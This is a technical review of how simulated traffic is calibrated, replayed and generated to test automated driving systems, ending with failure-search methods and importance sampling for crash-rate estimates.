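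They then built a social-force model for cars, adding forces for priority rules, slowing in bends, keeping a position within the lane, and reacting to pedestrians and cyclists. They coupled these forces to a simple steering model so that a car cannot move sideways as a pedestrian can. They set the parameters with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets of parameters, simulates the traffic with each, keeps the sets that come closest to the recording, and combines and slightly alters them to form the next generation.

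The simulated paths at Bendplatz spread out much as the recorded ones did, which Weber and colleagues call a proof of concept. They judged the match by eye, at the junction that had supplied the calibration data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

To generate mixed traffic, they proposed either retuning the human-driver model until it resembles an automated car or running several copies of a complete automated vehicle. They had not yet put the automated vehicle or their new social-force model into either simulator. They planned to use the same models for what they call adaptive replay-to-sim, where a recorded scene switches to simulation once the vehicle under test departs from the recorded driver's path.

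Later work in Braunschweig shows that fitting simulated paths to recordings does not ensure realistic timing. Flötteröd and Wagner adjusted SUMO's curves through the junction to fit the recordings, but left the driver settings at their defaults. The simulated vehicles tended to drive faster than the real ones, by an average of 2 to 3.5 m/s depending on the direction of travel. They also turned right more smoothly, possibly because the simulation left out roadside parking. The simulated hour contained no noticeably critical situations.

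Klitzke, Flötteröd and Wagner (2026), in *Towards Smarter Intersections Through Digital Twins*, inserted each vehicle into SUMO when the cameras detected it and let SUMO drive it from there. They could insert 333 of the 393 recorded vehicles, but only 159 of the 333 were crossing the junction at the same time as their real counterparts. Likely reasons include late detection, broken tracks, mismatched traffic lights and the lack of simulated pedestrians and cyclists. An encounter between two road users depends on both arriving within a second or two of each other, so a simulation with errors of this size can't reproduce particular near misses, even if its hourly totals are right.

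Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generative Microscopic Traffic Simulation*, criticise rule-based models such as the IDM for ignoring sideways movement and all traffic except the car directly ahead. They trained a generative model on motorway recordings and found that it produced more realistic traffic than the traditional models. With a rule-based model, however, an engineer can change the desired time gap T from 1.5 to 0.8 seconds and know exactly what the change means.

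### Why matching the traffic counts is not enough

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output resembles recorded traffic. Given recorded data O, it searches for the parameters θ that minimise an error measure f(O, O(θ)), where O(θ) is the simulator's output with those parameters. The data are often vehicle counts and average speeds from detectors in the road, because paths of individual vehicles are expensive to collect.

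In the IDM, drivers with different parameters can produce identical data of this kind. In a steady stream of 5-metre cars travelling at 15 m/s, with the parameters of the cautious driver above, the gaps are about 30 metres and a detector counts about 1,560 cars an hour. Raising the minimum gap to 5 metres and shortening the time gap to 1.3 seconds gives exactly the same count and speed, because the minimum gap plus the distance travelled in the time gap is still 24.5 metres (5 + 15 × 1.3). The parameters a and b have no effect when no car is accelerating, so the data contain no information about how hard these drivers would brake.

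Averages also hide differences between drivers. Suppose half the drivers want a time gap of 0.8 seconds and half want 2.2. The average is 1.5, and at 15 m/s the average spacing, the count and the speed are the same as before. But half the drivers now follow at 17 metres, which nobody did before. An engineer who extracts close-following scenarios from the two simulations would find none in the first and many in the second, although both fit the detector data perfectly.

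Errors in one part of the simulation can also cancel errors in another. If the simulated road has too little congestion, there may be too few cars or the drivers may follow each other too closely, and an algorithm tuning the simulation can compensate for one error by distorting the other part.

### The calibration illusion

*The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei et al., 2026) argues that calibration methods described as automatic depend on a lot of undocumented manual work. Researchers choose which parameters to adjust and over what range, fix others by trial and error, and use local knowledge to set up the initial traffic. Papers seldom mention the time step or the warm-up period, during which an empty road fills with cars. Hickert and colleagues found that changing one of these neglected parameters by 10% could more than double the error in the simulated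 speeds. Two teams using nominally the same method can therefore simulate very different traffic.

Readers also cannot easily tell which method is best. Of the papers proposing new methods that Hickert and colleagues reviewed, only one compared its method with more than one earlier method. In response, they published AutoTune, a benchmark for motorway traffic in SUMO, in August 2026. It covers parameters for demand, car following, lane changing, the simulation itself and differences between drivers, and it requires the published code for each method to contain the whole method.

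AutoTune compares five approaches:

- **SUMO default** calibrates only the demand and leaves everything else as installed.
- **Genetic algorithm** works as in Weber and colleagues' trial, with a wider set of parameters.
- **SPSA** (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all parameters at random by a small amount and moves in whichever direction reduces the error.
- **Simulation in the loop** searches for car-following and lane-changing parameters together, using only detector data.
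- **Memory-augmented IDM** estimates the IDM's parameters from the paths of individual cars and allows for errors that persist from one moment to the next.

The small test network is a 1.3-kilometre stretch of road with a slip road, where 400 vehicles drive for eight minutes. Its reference traffic is also simulated, so a perfect match is possible in principle. The table shows average errors over repeated runs.

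| Method | Vehicle counts | Headways (spacing between vehicles) | Speeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO default | 5.06 | 30.7 | 39.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.40 | 23.4 | 9.6 |
| SPSA | 3.59 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Simulation in the loop | 3.71 | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| Memory-augmented IDM | 5.93 | 27.8 | 32.9 |

SPSA and simulation in the loop have nearly the same count error, but SPSA's speed error is more than three times as large, a difference that comparing counts alone would miss. The memory-augmented IDM, which adjusts only how cars follow one another, did worse on counts than the uncalibrated default. Adding 5% random noise to the detector data visibly worsened the best method's result, even on this small road.

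The medium network covers three miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville in one direction. The large network covers four miles in both directions and uses recorded paths of individual vehicles as the reference. Hickert and colleagues provide speed plots for both networks but no table of errors. The simulations become less accurate as the road length, number of vehicles and duration increase. On the large network, they do not reproduce the stop-and-go waves in the real traffic. The genetic algorithm reproduced a day of constant congestion reasonably well but failed on a day with stop-and-go waves. Also adjusting the neglected parameters improved the results on the large network but did not bring back the waves.

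Motorways are easier to simulate than urban junctions in that drivers have few routes to choose from. A junction adds turning traffic, priority rules, cyclists and pedestrians, all with their own parameters. But the motorway benchmark is more demanding than most scenario tests because errors accumulate over hours and miles. A ten-second test that starts from a recorded scene gives the simulated drivers little time to drift from reality.

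A database built from simulated traffic is most vulnerable to error when its builders run the simulator for a long time and count how often events occur, as Weber and colleagues proposed for making a database more representative. Labelling these entries "calibrated" does not establish that close following, hard braking or small gaps occur as often in the simulator as on real roads. To judge that, a user would need to know which measurements the builders matched and how large the remaining errors were.

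To reproduce the entries, the user would also need the simulator version, the full set of parameters, the time step, the warm-up period and the random seeds. A tag that marks an entry as synthetic does not provide these. If the builders matched only traffic counts and average speeds, an engineer can use the simulated encounters as test cases but should not use their frequency to estimate exposure.

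## Changing what happens in a recorded scene

One advantage of a recorded scene over simulated traffic is that every road user in it really was at the recorded place and speed. The simplest way to turn such a scene into a test is log replay, in which software replaces one recorded car with the vehicle under test and moves everyone else along their recorded paths. This works as long as the vehicle under test drives much as the human did.

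Suppose a recording shows two cars driving at 50 km/h, 20 metres apart. In the simulation, an ADS replaces the human driver of the front car. The human drove on, but the ADS detects a child near the kerb and brakes at 3 m/s². The car behind keeps its recorded speed because its path is fixed. After 3.7 seconds it hits the front car with a speed difference of 39 km/h, and the simulator logs a crash. A real driver who started to brake equally hard one second after the ADS would have stopped about 6 metres behind it.

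Replay can also hide a crash. Suppose an oncoming driver slowed down because the recorded car had begun to turn left across the road. If an ADS instead waits at the line and turns two seconds later, the replayed car still slows, although a real driver would have had no reason to. The late turn therefore looks safer than it would have been.

Developers still use replay, which needs no model of human behaviour. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded paths. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) tested a driving agent among replayed human drivers. In one episode, a passenger asked the car to hurry. It changed lanes twice and after 10 seconds was 15 metres ahead of where the recorded driver had been, but the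 replayed drivers kept responding to the recorded car's position.

The agent crashed in 2.8% of episodes with one method of predicting danger and in 1.8% with another. In ten episodes only the first method crashed, and in five only the second did, so a few false crashes could change the ranking. A version given the recorded drivers' future movements never crashed. Some of the other two methods' crashes could still be false, because this version could also plan for the car behind not braking, which no driver on a real road needs to do.

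### Shadow mode and its false alarms

The attempt to repair log replay grew out of shadow mode, in which a human drives a real car while an ADS runs on board. The ADS receives the sensor data and computes what it would do, but it cannot steer or brake. Weber and colleagues describe a version called VAAFO (virtual assessment of automation in field operation), which Wachenfeld and Winner proposed in 2015. It has four steps:

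1. Software compares the human's path with the path the ADS wanted to take and passes on cases where the two differ by more than a set limit.
2. It corrects the ADS's picture of the surroundings, because the difference may come from a sensor error and not from a bad decision.
3. It rates the danger of the remaining cases.
4. It saves the dangerous ones in a database.

Shadow mode adds no risk to traffic, but everything after the ADS and the human driver disagree is hypothetical. If the ADS would have braked and the human did not, the real car behind drives through the ADS's virtual position, and the software reports a false alarm that someone has to remove by hand. A later proposal, illustrated for lane changes, reduces these false alarms by using simple behaviour models to move the other vehicles for a short time.

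Weber and colleagues also object that the database holds only cases in which one particular ADS, with one set of sensors, disagreed with its driver. A new software version would disagree in other scenes, which the database does not contain.

### Switching from replay to reaction

Adaptive replay-to-sim, which Weber and colleagues proposed for towns, starts from recordings that do not depend on any ADS, such as the drone film of the Aachen junctions. A test runs as follows:

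1. Software picks a car from the recording and gives its starting position and speed to the vehicle under test.
2. Everyone else follows their recorded path.
3. At each moment, an observer program measures the difference d between the recorded car's path and that of the vehicle under test.
4. When d exceeds a threshold, road-user models take over the surrounding traffic and can react from then on.
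5. If the engineer wants to know more, the simulation goes back to a moment before the paths separated and runs again with changed conditions, for instance with more aggressive drivers.

The threshold determines how soon other road users may react. In the two-car example, let d be the distance in metres between the recorded car and the vehicle under test, and suppose the modelled driver behind brakes as soon as the model takes over. The table shows the steady braking this driver needs to just avoid a crash.

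| Threshold | Model takes over after | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.6 s | 2.2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1.2 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1.8 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2.6 s | 5.9 m/s² |

With a threshold of 10 metres, an ordinary slowdown becomes an emergency. If the modelled driver also takes a second to react, the crash is unavoidable, and the test gives the same false result as log replay.

A very small threshold has a different drawback. Drivers who took the same turn at Aachen spread out across the lane, so almost any ADS will soon be half a metre away from the recorded path. The models then take over immediately in nearly every test, and the recording supplies little more than the starting positions.

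Switching from a recorded driver to a model can itself disturb the scene. Suppose the recorded driver was following at 17 metres and 15 m/s, and the model represents the cautious driver from the previous section, with a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the model immediately brakes at 1.4 m/s², although nothing in the scene has changed. An engineer can avoid this by fitting the model to each recorded driver before the switch, but steady driving is a poor guide to how a driver brakes, as it is in detector data.

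Going back to an earlier point in the scene lets the engineer check whether a reported danger was a false alarm, and vary one condition at a time to find out what made the ADS depart from the human's path. Drone film shows where each road user went, at least up to the edge of the picture, so the modeller need not guess their destinations. Engineers can also use the same recordings to test several ADSs, or make several cars in one scene automated.

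Aerial video does not show what the car's own sensors would have detected, so the method needs a sensor model as well as road-user models. Weber and colleagues suggested recording from the air and from a car at the same time to check one recording against the other.

They had not finished the method in 2021. IPG Automotive's *ARTS* (2022) describes a proof of concept on the Aachen recordings in CarMaker, the company's vehicle simulator. It defines the threshold as above but gives no value for it and no results showing how much the outcome depends on it. Scenario.center switches to a driver model only when there is a false collision. This removes the obvious errors, but the results still include recorded drivers who narrowly miss the vehicle under test without reacting.

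### Learning to drive from recordings

After the switch, the result depends on the models that control the road users. The rule-based models from the previous section can do this, but the IDM reacts only to the car directly ahead. Many developers therefore train models on recorded traffic, so that simulated drivers can respond to everything in the scene that influenced real drivers.

The most direct method is imitation learning, in particular behaviour cloning. The training data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that a driver took in it. The model π, with adjustable parameters θ, learns to make its average error as small as possible:

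L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, and ℓ measures the error for one pair, for example the squared difference between predicted and recorded steering. The input is typically a top-down view of the surroundings and the car's own state. The output is a steering, accelerator and brake command, or a short planned path. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a single-driver model of this kind suits the task because it uses what a driver can observe, without access to other people's intentions.

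A user can choose the starting scene and the training recordings, but has little other control. To simulate impatient drivers, the user has to find recordings of impatient drivers.

Behaviour cloning goes wrong when small errors add up. A simulated driver who steers one degree off course at 15 m/s is 26 centimetres out of place after one second and 2.1 metres after eight. Real drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain few examples of a car that far off course. With so little data for that situation, the model is likely to make larger errors.

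### Motion as a sequence of tokens

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, work with a model that predicts motion much as a language model predicts text. Software first sorts recorded movements into a fixed vocabulary of short template movements, called tokens, and turns the map into tokens too. For each road user, the model then gives every movement in the vocabulary a probability, draws one and moves the road user accordingly. It feeds the new positions back in and repeats the process. If S is the state of all road users and C the map, the probability of a whole scene is the product of the steps:

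P(scene) = π(S₁ | past, C) × π(S₂ | past, C) × π(S₃ | past, C) × …

The "past" includes the steps the model has already generated. Each new step depends on where all the road users are by then, so a simulated driver can respond when the vehicle under test brakes.

Pei and colleagues trained their model on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 seconds each. The model takes the map and about one second of recorded motion and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. In one junction scene, a car slowed for a crossing pedestrian before turning right in one version and took the turn fast in another.

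A user who wants the fast turn can only keep sampling from the model until it appears. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) add in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* that token models can drop rarer kinds of behaviour in favour of the dominant ones, which would make unusual drivers the hardest to sample.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

Token models also accumulate errors, because in basic training they always predict the next step from a correct, recorded past. Closed-loop fine-tuning makes the model continue from its own output instead. In one such technique, CAT-K ("closest among top K"), the software takes the K movements the model rates most likely at each step, picks the one that stays nearest to the recorded path and trains the model to assign it a higher probability. The model thus learns to recover from small mistakes.

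This still does not train the model directly to avoid crashes or stay on the road. Those outcomes are yes-or-no facts about a finished simulation, and ordinary training needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters. Pei and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, which works from a score:

1. The model simulates a whole scene.
2. A program scores the result between 0 and 1 for how closely its statistics, including crashes and cars leaving the road, resemble the recording.
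3. The training makes the chosen movements more likely if the score is above 0.77, roughly what the model already achieved on average, and less likely if it is below.
4. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier version.

A further round of CAT-K follows, because reinforcement learning can erase some of what the model learned from the recordings. The full sequence raised the score on a small set of validation scenes from 0.7725 to 0.7746, while two rounds of CAT-K without reinforcement learning reached 0.7730. Replacing the new reinforcement learning method with each of three established ones left the model worse than it was after a single round of CAT-K. The gains are small, and a later section discusses what such scores measure.

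Both kinds of fine-tuning use the recording as the standard. If a simulated car ahead brakes where the real one did not, CAT-K still pulls the follower towards the real follower's recorded position. In training, the mismatch between simulation and recording is usually small because the software keeps every road user near the recorded path. When a vehicle under test brakes hard for a child, the mismatch is large, and the model has to react in a situation unlike those in which it learned to correct itself.

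### Generating a whole scene and steering it

Diffusion models generate whole future paths rather than building them one time step at a time. They start with random noise in place of every road user's path and remove the noise in stages until a plausible set of paths remains. The input is again the map and the recent past, and the output is a set of paths in which the road users' movements fit together. A user can steer the process by adding a term at each stage that favours certain results, such as a smaller gap between two cars.

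Pei and colleagues, who favour token models, object that diffusion models are slow, lose quality over long periods and have trouble with interactions between road users. Lu and colleagues say diffusion models capture varied behaviour well, but warn that guidance is hard to tune and that too much of it produces unrealistic paths. In testing, paths generated all at once cannot respond to an ADS that does something unexpected a second later, so the model has to regenerate the rest of the scene at short intervals.

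Lu and colleagues trained a related model that gives each simulated driver four settings, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. To calculate a recorded driver's speed setting, for example, software adds up a penalty for speed over the scene and compares the total with other drivers' totals. The model trains on the recorded paths together with the values of all four settings, sometimes with one or more values hidden. A user can then fix one driver's speed setting and leave that driver's other three settings open.

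This comes closest to the what-if control that Weber and colleagues wanted when they spoke of more aggressive drivers. How well it works differs by setting:

- Speed and acceleration respond steadily when the user changes the setting.
- Safety responds too, but only after the researchers replaced fixed danger limits in the training data with gradual ones. With fixed limits, most drivers had received no useful label because they were never near a hazard.
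- Keeping to the road responds only under some ways of measuring it. Scenes differ in how easy it is to leave the road, and on a motorway even a careless driver rarely does, so the researchers subtract what is typical for the scene.

Lu and colleagues also warn that a setting can appear to work for the wrong reason. For example, a driver can avoid the speed penalty by standing still, which is not what an engineer who asked for a slow driver intended. They recommend checking whether the resulting motion is physically plausible. They also do not claim that the settings show what a driver actually wanted. A low safety value means that the driver came close to others, which can happen because the driver was aggressive or because someone else cut off a cautious driver.

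Self-play starts without recordings. Simulated drivers learn by driving among one another and collecting rewards that the user defines, such as points for progress and a penalty for crashes. The trained drivers react to everything around them, but in whatever way earns the most points. Training takes a lot of computation, and changing a reward usually means training again. Lu and colleagues also note that the resulting behavior is often less realistic.

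### Scenes from a sentence and scenes with sensor data

Language models can also write scenarios. Given a sentence such as "a child runs out from behind a parked van", a model can produce a scenario file, program code for a simulator or a guidance term for a diffusion model. This automates the step from a functional scenario to a concrete one, and the model fills in any details the sentence leaves out.

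A file that runs without errors may still fail to produce the intended encounter. Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s from 40 metres away and the child needs one second to reach its lane. If the model has the child start after one second, the car is still 20 metres away when the child enters the lane. If the child starts after five seconds, the car has already passed, and the simulator records an uneventful drive. A developer therefore has to run each file and measure whether the encounter took place before adding the file to a database. The numbers that the language model chose also don't show how often such an event happens.

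The models described so far produce positions and speeds. World models, which generate what happens next in an environment, can also produce sensor data. According to Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* (2026), Waymo adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate driving scenes with data from both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The examples include encounters with elephants, which fleets have probably rarely recorded.

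Other developers have similar models. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, released GAIA-2 in 2025. It generates video for several cameras at once, and a user can set the car's movement, the other road users and the weather. NVIDIA offers a family of world models called Cosmos, which developers can adapt to driving.

Generated sensor data would fill the gap in adaptive replay-to-sim, where the drone footage shows a pedestrian but not how a dark coat looks to a camera. However, failures would be harder to interpret. If the ADS misses a generated pedestrian, its perception may be weak, or the image may contain an error that no real camera would produce. Distinguishing these causes requires comparing the ADS's performance on generated and real data from the same kind of scene, and for a scene such as an elephant on the road, there may be no real data.

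### Replacing the driver

Developers can also keep the recorded traffic and change who is driving. When an ADS fails to avoid a crash, regulators and courts will want to know whether a good human driver would have avoided it. A reference driver model simulates such a driver to provide a standard for comparison.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, and estimates when that driver would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used it in reconstructed fatal crashes in which another road user had made the dangerous move. In the 16 conflicts that arose, Waymo's software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and the NIEON driver removed 84%.

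Waymo (2026) introduced a successor in June 2026, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD also decides how to respond, by braking, swerving or both, and can change its mind as the situation develops. Its basis is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so that what they observe stays close to what they expect and prefer. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe how the model works at each moment:

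1. **Seeing.** The model does not receive the other car's exact distance and speed. It receives the angle that the car fills in the driver's view and how fast that angle grows, and it cannot detect growth below a limit. For a given closing speed, the angle grows about nine times more slowly at 60 metres than at 20, so the model notices a distant car's braking late, as people do.
2. **Predicting.** It imagines many possible paths for the other car and favours those that obey traffic rules. Once the other car breaks a rule, the model relaxes this assumption.
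3. **Doubting the plan.** It adds up a quantity called surprise, which grows faster the worse the present plan looks. The model keeps its plan until the total reaches a threshold.
4. **Planning again.** It then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best one. Good plans avoid collisions, keep a safe margin, stay in lane, hold the desired speed and need little braking or steering.
5. **Acting.** Moving the foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

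In one simulated case, the model follows a car at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The car ahead starts to brake hard at 0.8 seconds. The model perceives the braking at 1.4 seconds, surprise reaches the threshold at 2.0 seconds, and the model's own car begins to slow at 2.2 seconds. The total response time is 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand on two kinds of conflict. For a braking car ahead, they compared 896 simulations with published results on how fast and how hard people brake. For an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, they used a driving-simulator study from Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions. They then kept the parameters fixed and tested them on a third conflict, in which a car turns right at a red light into the driver's lane. The human data for this conflict came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada, with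 26 first responses for each of two versions.

The model matched the participants well on this unseen case, with median reaction times generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. Both the model and the participants avoided most collisions when the other car had first stopped at the line, and often crashed when it had not. In one version of the oncoming-car conflict, however, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs, because one set of parameters represented every driver.

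Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the build-up of surprise, or when it predicted a single path for the other car with certainty, the model avoided every collision in the red-light conflict, so it needed these human limitations to crash as often as the participants had.

Waymo presents its reference driver, ReD, as careful and competent, but the researchers fitted it to ordinary participants in a simulator. In the middle version of the oncoming-car conflict, where most participants crashed, the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. With ten times as many plans to choose from, it crashed in 51.6%. An ADS that crashed in 70% of those runs would look better than the first version of the model and worse than the second, because of a single setting.

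ReD also has limits that matter for large-scale use. Schumann and colleagues tested it against one other vehicle at a time, added the relevant traffic rules separately for each conflict, and assumed that the other vehicle does not react. If ReD swerves early and a real driver would have braked in response, the simulation leaves out that braking, as log replay does. The vision part does not yet cover a pedestrian who steps out from the side. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can test the model on other conflicts.

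### What people would have done

ReD's creators wrote human limitations into the model because recordings contain too few emergencies for a model to learn those limitations. They also tried ADAPT, a learned prediction model, in the oncoming-car conflict, but it did not capture human behaviour well. Schumann and colleagues suggest that ADAPT's training goal was too simple and that its training data contained too few critical scenes.

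More data would help with rare events, but it would not solve the harder problem that a recording shows only what happened in each scene. Testing an ADS means asking what would have happened if one car had acted differently. Rahmani and colleagues count the validity of such counterfactual answers among the requirements that earlier surveys have not fully addressed.

A model can predict recordings accurately for the wrong reason. Suppose that in 95 of 100 recorded cases where a car brakes and the one behind it brakes too, both drivers are approaching a red light. A model that has learned to brake for red lights and ignore the car ahead predicts these 95 cases correctly. But if the model controls a car behind an ADS that brakes at a green light because of a child near the kerb, the model's car will not brake, and its high score on recordings would not have revealed this flaw.

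Engineers can look for recorded scenes in which the car ahead did brake at a green light, but there are few of them, and the circumstances differ. The driver behind may also have seen the child, or may have left a longer gap because the car ahead was already driving oddly. Removing these differences requires an experiment in which the front car brakes at a randomly chosen moment.

The Leeds study comes close to this, because a computer steered the oncoming car along a set path whatever the participant did. Its results show how a group of people responded to a staged danger in a simulator, but not what a particular driver in Aachen would have done on a given day. In the first example, the recording shows the driver behind the front car travelling at 50 km/h without braking, so any braking by that driver in a simulation comes from the model.

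## Finding dangerous cases and estimating how often they occur

When simulated road users can react, a developer can run one scene in thousands of variations. The results can help show whether the ADS can fail or how often it will fail on real roads, two questions that people often confuse. If an algorithm selects 1,000 cut-ins because they are hard and the ADS crashes in 300 of them, engineers have 300 crashes to study, but 30% is not its crash rate on real roads. If the ADS instead completes 100,000 cut-ins, sampled in the proportions found in real traffic, without a crash, that supports a claim about the rate, but the sample may not include any of the kinds of cut-in that make it fail.

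Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguishes test methods from falsification methods. Test methods choose scenarios without looking at how the system performs, so developers can compare several systems on the same set. Falsification methods use the result of each run to choose the next scenario. They usually find failures in fewer runs, but the scenarios they collect depend on the system tested, which makes them a poor basis for comparing systems or estimating a failure rate.

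### How a search for failures works

A logical scenario can produce far too many concrete scenarios to run them all, so a search runs a small fraction of them and moves towards the dangerous ones.

The engineer first decides what the search may change, such as the settings of a driver model, the moment a lane change starts, or a road user's whole path. Adding variables slows the search, but using too few may exclude the case that matters. Klischat warns that rule-based driver models are a weak choice because changing their settings rarely produces a driver who puts others in danger.

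The search also needs a measure of danger, often the time to collision (TTC). A genetic algorithm, which Weber and colleagues used for calibration, can search by keeping the scenarios with the smallest TTC instead of those closest to a recording. It continues until the ADS crashes or the TTC stops falling, but it can get stuck. For example, if harder braking by the car ahead lowers the TTC a little each time, the search may keep refining the braking and never try a late cut-in that would have caused a crash. Other searches use reinforcement learning to train the surrounding drivers to be adversarial, that is, to make the ADS fail.

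TTC also misses some dangers. It is usually calculated as if everyone keeps their present speed and direction, and for one threat at a time. A car slowly closing on a van has the same TTC whether the next lane is empty or occupied by a lorry, although the lorry removes one way out. Klischat therefore measures the drivable area, which covers every position the car could still reach without a collision, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to change the other vehicles' paths so that this area shrinks. The calculation doesn't involve any particular ADS, so the same scenarios can be used to test many systems. Klischat and co-workers automated the whole process with maps from OpenStreetMap and traffic from SUMO, and added the results to the public CommonRoad database.

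### Limits on the search

An unrestricted search will place another car where nobody could avoid it. Suppose a car cuts in at a steady speed, 10 m/s slower than the vehicle under test, and the best possible system starts to brake after 0.5 seconds at 8 m/s². The gap shrinks by 5 metres before the braking starts and by another 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres during it. Any gap below 11.25 metres therefore ends in a crash whatever the software does. An ADS that takes one second to react needs 16.25 metres. If the engineer restricts the search to gaps above 11.25 metres, every crash it finds will have a gap between 11.25 and 16.25 metres and will result from the slow reaction.

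Klischat sets this limit by requiring the drivable area to leave at least one safe path. Some researchers discard unavoidable collisions as meaningless, but they can still be useful, for example to check whether the ADS reduces impact speed.

The other road users' acceleration and steering must also be physically possible. One method that Klischat reviews builds traffic rules into the training of adversarial drivers, so that their rule-breaking does not cause the collisions. Applied strictly, this limit would exclude real dangers, such as people running red lights. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. However, it does not estimate the total rate of all failures, and its likelihood estimate is only as good as the model of how people normally drive.

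### Synthetic collisions beside real ones

Limits make each case possible, but the collection as a whole may still not resemble real collisions. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, *Automated Software Engineering*, 2025) compares synthetic collisions with real ones. Its synthetic cases came from DeepScenario, a public dataset that shares its name with the aerial-recording company mentioned earlier. The dataset's creators ran Apollo, an existing ADS, on a map of San Francisco in the SVL simulator. They varied the traffic at random, by greedy search and by reinforcement learning, and searched for short TTCs, small distances to obstacles and high jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration). Of the 33,530 scenarios, 1,050 ended in a collision, and Song and colleagues kept all but one of these.

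The real cases came from the reports that manufacturers must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles after a collision. Song and colleagues started with the 603 reports up to June 2023 and excluded older ones that were hard to read and those in which a person was driving, which left 282.

| Share of collisions | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
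| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Side swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |

DeepScenario tested rain and clear weather equally, which explains why its collisions are split evenly between them. The even split also raises a doubt about the simulator, SVL, because there should have been more collisions in the rain if rain had made driving harder. The dataset's first author confirmed in an interview that SVL's weather was unrealistic in some respects, and that a car could fly into the air after a collision.

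The California reports are not enough to determine how dangerous rain is. It rained in San Francisco on about 19% of days in 2023, and 5% of the collisions happened in rain. But Song and colleagues had no record of how much the manufacturers had driven in the rain, so the small share of collisions may mean that rain is harmless or that the cars were rarely driven in it.

Song and colleagues also turned each collision into a list of its weather, light, road surface, road condition and collision type, and measured the distance between the lists. By this measure the synthetic collisions were similar to the real ones, and 17 of the 24 distinct synthetic cases had an exact match. This is weak evidence of realism, because two kinds of weather, two light levels and six collision types allow only 24 distinct cases, and the synthetic dataset contained all of them. Two rear-end collisions on a clear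 day count as identical whatever their speeds and distances. The researchers could not easily extract more detail, because the simulator's maker stopped supporting it in 2022. The real collisions also involved driving systems other than Apollo, which may explain some of the differences.

They recommend covering a wider range of conditions, including snow and damaged roads, and checking that simulated rain affects tyres and sensors as real rain does. Developers should repeat the search in several simulators, since a crash that occurs in only one may result from an error in that simulator. Manufacturers should publish when and where they test. If a search finds a new kind of collision, developers should check it in field tests and use the results to correct the simulation.

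Song and colleagues also want real collisions to guide the proportions in synthetic sets, which makes sense for estimating a rate. For finding failures, however, the 106 synthetic collisions with pedestrians are more useful than the four or so that a set with the real proportion would contain, provided that the simulated pedestrians move plausibly.

### Importance sampling

Simulating scenarios in their natural proportions gives a crash rate directly, but almost every run is uneventful, as on real roads. Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenarios more often, then corrects the crash rate for the oversampling.

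Let p(x) be the natural probability of scenario x, and C(x) the probability that the vehicle under test crashes in it. The crash rate R per encounter is the sum over all scenarios:

R = Σ p(x) × C(x)

The developer now chooses different probabilities q(x) for the simulation. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

R = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn with the probabilities q, in which each crash counts with the weight w = p / q. For N simulated runs, the estimate is

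R ≈ (1/N) × (sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash)

The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every scenario in which a crash could naturally happen, because the estimate leaves out any scenario that the simulation never draws.

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is severe, and the ADS crashes in 2% of the severe ones and never in the others. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. In 10,000 runs that keep the natural proportion of severe cut-ins, the developer can expect ten severe cut-ins and 0.2 crashes, so will most likely see no crash.

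If the developer makes one run in five severe, the weight of a severe cut-in is 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005. The 10,000 runs now contain about 2,000 severe cut-ins and 40 crashes:

R ≈ 40 × 0.005 / 10,000 = 0.00002

The estimate is right on average, with a random error of about 16%. Sampling cases in their natural proportions would take about 2 million runs to reach the same precision, so the method is 200 times faster.

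The calculation is correct only if the natural probability is 0.001. If it is really 0.003, the weight should be 0.015 and the true crash rate from this cause is 0.00006, but the developer still computes 0.00002, a third of the true rate. A million runs would reduce the random error to under 2% but would not correct the estimate, because every run uses the same wrong weight.

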